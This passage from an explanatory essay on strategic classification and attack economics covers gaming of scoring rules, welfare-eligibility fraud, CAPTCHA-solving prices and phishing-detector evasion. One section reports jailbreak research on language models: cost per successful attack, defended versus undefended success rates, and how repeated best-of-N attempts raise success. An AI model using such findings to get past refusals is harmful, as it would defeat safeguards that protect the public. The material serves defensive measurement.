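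Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also find that a firm can weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve if it equalises acceptance rates between groups without anticipating how people will respond. A firm that anticipates these responses can meet the same fairness rule and keep that incentive. The experiments simulated people's choices using statistics from real credit scores.

The mix of features a designer rewards matters as well as the height of the bar. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, describe a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. Suppose an hour of each has these effects:

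| Activity | Test marks | Homework marks | Grade if both count equally | Grade if the test counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Studying is never the fastest way to raise a single mark, but it raises both. It therefore pays best as long as the test counts for between a third and two-thirds of the grade. In general, the teacher can make studying the best choice exactly when

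(test marks from studying ÷ test marks from cheating) + (homework marks from studying ÷ homework marks from copying) ≥ 1.

The sum here is 2/3 + 2/3. If an hour of cheating or copying earned 5 marks, the sum would be 2/5 + 2/5, and the student could replace each hour of study with 0.4 hours of cheating and 0.4 of copying, get the same marks and save 12 minutes. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks could prevent this. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any such scheme can produce a given pattern of effort, a simple weighted sum can too, and they give a fast way to find the weights. A rule that nobody could influence would stop the cheating, but it would also remove the reason to study.

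The teacher in this model knows what each activity achieves, but real designers often don't. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement as the average change that people's responses cause in their true labels. Their example is a company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source software. The policy improves the applicants if contributing makes people better programmers, but it only produces contributions if the link is just that good programmers contribute more. Records of past applicants can look the same in both cases.

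Miller and colleagues prove that designing incentives for improvement requires working out which variables cause which. Suppose two variables are linked, but nobody knows which causes the other. One is the label, people can change only the other, and we want a rule that leads them to improve the label. Under mild conditions, such a rule exists only if the variable people can change is the cause, so anyone who could always find these rules could also work out the direction of every link. Experiments can reveal causes, but past data alone are usually not enough.

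A classifier doesn't need to reward only the causes of an outcome, either. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but if studying is the easiest way to raise the mark, rewarding it still leads people to learn. So whether a change is gaming depends on how much effort it takes as well as on its effects. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) gives a learning method that accounts for changes in features and the changes in labels they cause. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) identifies which linear classifiers lead fully informed agents to put their effort where the designer wants it, and shows that finding one can be computationally difficult.

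Some responses to a classifier harm the people who make them. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child-welfare tool that counts a family's use of public services, such as food stamps, as a sign of risk, so families may avoid help they need. A designer who treats this avoidance only as missing data might look for other signs of the same need, which would give families more reason to avoid help.

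### Security checks as a social burden

Security measures put the same kind of burden on honest users, who must solve a puzzle at login, pass an identity check or wait out a delay on large payments to be treated as honest. If a check takes ten seconds and a site has a million honest logins a day, its users lose nearly 2,800 hours a day. The defender's error rate doesn't include that time, just as the college's doesn't include the price of tutoring.

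Unequal burdens can be a worse problem here than in admissions, because attackers may pass a check more easily than honest users. A criminal group can automate a puzzle or buy stolen documents in bulk, while an honest user with poor eyesight or no passport may struggle to pass once. A stricter check then turns away some honest users before it stops the attackers. Checks work better if they burden attackers more than honest users. A limit on messages per hour does this when most people send only a few.

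The distinction between gaming and improvement applies here too. A company whose newsletters land in the spam folder might take people who never signed up off its mailing list and add a working unsubscribe link. These changes help the newsletters pass the filter by making them less like spam. A provider that treated every adjustment after a rejection as evasion would punish senders who had fixed the problem and give them less reason to fix the next one.

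## Are real attackers held back by cost?

Raising the cost of an attack deters only attackers who compare that cost with what they stand to gain. Simulated attackers are designed to make this comparison. Evidence about real attackers is scarcer because they seldom disclose what they spend and earn. Some evidence comes from welfare offices' records of people gaming public rules, and from markets with visible prices where some attackers buy tools and labour.

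### Welfare scores and hidden televisions

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed poor households and gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people. The government gave local officials the scoring formula some time after July 1997. From 1998 onwards, the number of people at each score dropped sharply just above 47. Household surveys with no benefits at stake showed no such drop. Colombia's scores had the bunching that researchers failed to find in American credit scores and Yelp ratings.

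Local officials seem to have done much of the cheating. Camacho and Conover flagged about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to others' in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% had scores below 47, compared with about half of the people in a national survey from 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. An agent whose cost rose with each point would have stopped at 47. But the cost of inventing a whole questionnaire doesn't depend on how far the score is lowered, so a 31 costs no more than a 47.

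The cheating did respond to other costs. In Camacho and Conover's model, a mayor lowers the scores of a share p of the people above the cut-off, where

p = B/c.

Here B is the electoral benefit of cheating, and c measures how steeply the mayor's costs, such as the risk of getting caught, rise with the amount of cheating. As the model predicts, the drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were close. It was smaller in places with more community organisations and newspaper readers, where cheating was riskier, although this evidence is only suggestive. Before the formula came out, many mayors instead held more interviews around elections, when voters often thought an interview was enough to qualify.

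In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) added questions to a 2015 Indonesian census of 25 million households that the government uses to allocate aid. In randomly chosen provinces, the census asked about flat-screen televisions. Six months later, households in those provinces were 15% less likely to report owning one in a separate survey. *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies*, a summary from the poverty research network J-PAL, gives the drop as 1.7 percentage points from a baseline of 11%. Television sales didn't fall, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96% of the drop was misreporting. A year later the difference had disappeared. Questions about SIM cards, toilets and rooms had no detectable effect.

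The government kept its formula secret, so households could only guess which answers mattered. Even so, the experiment helps to show that a designer has to measure the cost of misreporting a feature, not the cost of actually changing it. Failing to mention a television to a surveyor takes almost no effort, even though going without one is a real sacrifice. A cost function based on the price of televisions would have made this feature look much harder to game than it was.

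### What attackers pay

CAPTCHAs are puzzles, such as reading distorted letters, that websites use to tell people from programs. Attackers who need thousands of accounts can pay a service to solve the puzzles. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, bought solutions from these services and worked for them. They found that the price had fallen from about $10 per 1,000 puzzles in 2006 to as little as $1, as the services recruited workers in countries with lower wages.

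After that the price barely changed. Krebs on Security (2012), a news site about computer crime, reported 70 cents to $1 per 1,000. *Turing in His Grave*, by the security company F5, gave a range of $1 to $3 for about 2020, of which workers received roughly 40 cents. hCaptcha's *How much is Google's bot detection really worth?* put the cost of beating Google's puzzles at under $1, with no real increase since 2016, though hCaptcha sells a rival product.

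A puzzle protects an account only if solving it costs more than the account is worth to the attacker. In a hypothetical example from F5's *How Cybercriminals Bypass CAPTCHA*, an attacker tries a million stolen passwords and pays about $1,000 to get past the puzzles. If 1.5% of the passwords work, the attacker gains 15,000 accounts for about 7 cents each. The puzzles therefore deter only attackers who expect to make less than about 7 cents per account.

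Similar arithmetic applies to spam. In 2010, a leading program for posting advertisements on web forums cost $540, and its competitors cost between $97 and $297. Suppose a spammer buys the leading program, solves one puzzle for each post, and pays $1 per 1,000 puzzles. A million posts then cost $1,540, or about 0.15 cents each, and the spammer breaks even by making one sale, at a $10 profit, for every 6,500 posts. If a filter removes nine posts in ten, the spammer needs one sale for every 650 posts that get through. These sums leave out labour and blocked accounts, and they don't show what spammers earn. But as Motoyama and colleagues point out, the existence of paid solving services shows that some attackers value the accounts at more than the price of solving the puzzles.

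Attackers also switch methods when another becomes cheaper. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that a $10,000 program able to solve 30% of one type of puzzle would have to solve about 20 million before it became cheaper than human labour at 50 cents per 1,000. Websites usually changed their puzzles long before that, so the researchers expected people to keep doing most of the solving unless there was a technical breakthrough. *Broken Gates* (2026) cites research showing that AI solvers now rival human workers at the major services, and describes most malicious actors as driven by cost.

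*COGNITION* (2025) measured what it costs to solve puzzles with general-purpose AI models that can read images. Each success cost less than 10 cents on the types the models handled well. On six harder types it cost ten to a hundred times more, which made large-scale attacks unattractive at the prices of the time. But even 10 cents is about a hundred times what services that use human solvers charge. The cost of one method is therefore only an upper limit on what an attacker has to pay, because another method may be cheaper.

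### Getting past deployed classifiers

Researchers often attack classifiers by computing gradients, as in adversarial training. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents for real cases of this and found none. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a sample of the rest and found that attackers had used tricks that were decades old.

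The data may miss the most skilful attacks, since a page that completely evaded the detector would not have received an uncertain score. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. Three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeated that there was no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients and aren't meant to query it.

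These findings fit a cost model, in which attackers use the least costly method that works. Simpler attacks may still be good enough, so the findings don't show that gradient attacks cost too much to be worthwhile. A defender who blocks the simple attacks could make the sophisticated ones more common.

Researchers also know little about what such attacks cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences and found only three that gave a cost in dollars, none of which included people's time. Most researchers who measure the cost of an attack count the queries it sends to the classifier. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 but submitted first. An attacker whose time is expensive might prefer the third-placed team's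 approach.

### Cost per success against language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers try to get answers anyway. The share of requests on which they succeed doesn't show how much work each success takes. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, therefore calculate

cost per success = average effort per request ÷ success rate.

The effort includes work on requests the attacker eventually abandons. Miah and colleagues trained two small models to look for signs of manipulation before answering. In one test, an automated attacker made as many as ten attempts at each harmful request. The last column of the table shows the formula applied to the results.

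| Model | Success within ten attempts | Average attempts per request | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 90.8% | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, defended | 38.3% | 8.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 95.8% | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, defended | 16.7% | 9.2 | 55.1 |

The average number of attempts less than tripled, but the cost per success rose about fivefold for Llama and sixteenfold for Qwen. For seven attacks that take several messages or rounds, the defence raised the cost of attacking Llama by a factor of between 3.1 and 122. A defence can also raise attackers' costs by refusing more requests overall, including those from honest users. But the defended Llama model fully answered 93% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, about as many as the original. The figure was only 53% for the rival defence with the next-lowest attack success rate.

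A second measure is the number of attempts needed for a given success rate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each harmful request has its own chance of success per attempt. Repeated attempts soon succeed on the easy requests and leave the hard ones, so progress slows down. After many attempts N, the share of requests that have never succeeded is roughly

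A / N^α,

where A and α depend on how the chances vary between requests. If α is 0.5, halving the remaining failures takes four times as many attempts. Feng and colleagues fitted the formula to 100 attempts per request and predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

In three combinations of attack and model, reaching a 95% success rate took 223, 320 and 484 attempts per request. One attack had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher one after fifteen, so a test that allows only one attempt can mislead a defender about which attack is more dangerous. The models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, were small and already old, so the numbers may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

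Both measures count effort in attempts or similar units, which a defender must convert into money to judge whether an attack is profitable. At an assumed tenth of a cent per attempt, 484 attempts cost 48 cents. If the defender suspended accounts after a few harmful requests, the attacker would also have to pay for new accounts, a cost neither measure includes. Motoyama and colleagues described a similar effect with CAPTCHAs. Many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven wrong answers, so an inaccurate CAPTCHA-solving program was of limited use even though each try was almost free.

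### When a high cost does not protect

Suppose that developing an attack costs F, each use costs c, each success is worth g and every use succeeds. If the attacker can use it n times, the attack pays when

n(g − c) > F.

A defender can make the attack unprofitable by raising F or c, or by keeping n small. This stops working if the prize is very large. In the college example, an applicant who values admission at 100 instead of 10 would be willing to raise their score by up to 100 points, enough to get from the bottom of the scale to the top.

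A high development cost also gives little protection if the attacker can easily reuse one success. The Colombian records with 45,000 matching scores suggest that someone worked out one set of answers and copied it. A website can limit the reuse of a CAPTCHA program by changing its puzzles, but a language model's developer can't limit the reuse of a harmful answer that someone has already posted online. The cost per success may then greatly overstate the protection, because other people can use the answer without repeating the work.

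An attacker who wants to cause harm may have no financial gain to weigh against the cost. Raising the cost can still change the attacker's method, reduce the number of attempts or make the attack unaffordable. But the limit is then what the attacker can spend, which may be far more than any profit would justify. The defender therefore has to guess the attacker's budget, as in the worst-case view.

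Costs can also fall after the defender has measured them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose, for illustration, that AI did all the work of raising scores in the college example and its price followed this trend. After a year, an applicant who could once afford 10 points could afford 130, which is more than the whole 100-point scale, so every applicant could reach every cut-off.

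The result is very different if AI does only part of the work. If half the cost of a point initially goes to a human tutor whose fee stays the same, a point costs about 0.54 after a year and an applicant can afford 18. Even if AI were free, the tutor's fee would limit the applicant to 20. Human wages may similarly explain why the price of solving CAPTCHAs stayed near $1 per 1,000 for so long.

Where AI does account for the whole cost, a defence that multiplies it by k loses its advantage after about

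12 · ln k / ln 13 months.

A threefold increase in attackers' costs lasts about five months, a tenfold increase eleven months and a hundredfold increase 22 months. On this trend, the lower end of the extra cost that *COGNITION* found for harder puzzles in December 2025 would disappear by about November 2026. But Epoch AI's estimate concerns benchmarks, and the cost of attacks may fall faster or more slowly. Defenders can also use cheaper AI and change the task attackers have to perform.

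### Which attackers a cost model fits

The case for a cost model is strongest for fraud and spam, businesses that repeat the same operation so many times that small differences in cost per attempt affect their profits. Kireev and colleagues expect financially motivated attackers to know their costs and gains "by practical necessity", although defenders find these harder to estimate. But a defence that makes typical fraud unprofitable may not stop a rare attacker who stands to gain much more, like the Kenyan fraudster.

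Manipulating search rankings is similar, since website owners do it to attract customers and can buy software to do it. The forum-posting program that Motoyama and colleagues bought for $540 was well known among people who do this. But its price shows what some of them were willing to spend, not what they earned from a higher ranking. The Colombian evidence extends the model to officials who seek votes and risk exposure, although a defender would find votes and exposure harder to value in money.

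There is much less evidence for a cost model of saboteurs, terrorists and governments with political aims. The field evidence here comes from people who wanted money, benefits or votes, and mostly from attacks frequent enough to leave a market or a statistical pattern, which someone who intends to attack only once does not leave. A criminal who breaks into a company's computers for profit may also sell the access to a saboteur who wants to shut the company down, and the most the criminal can afford to spend then depends on what the damage is worth to the saboteur.
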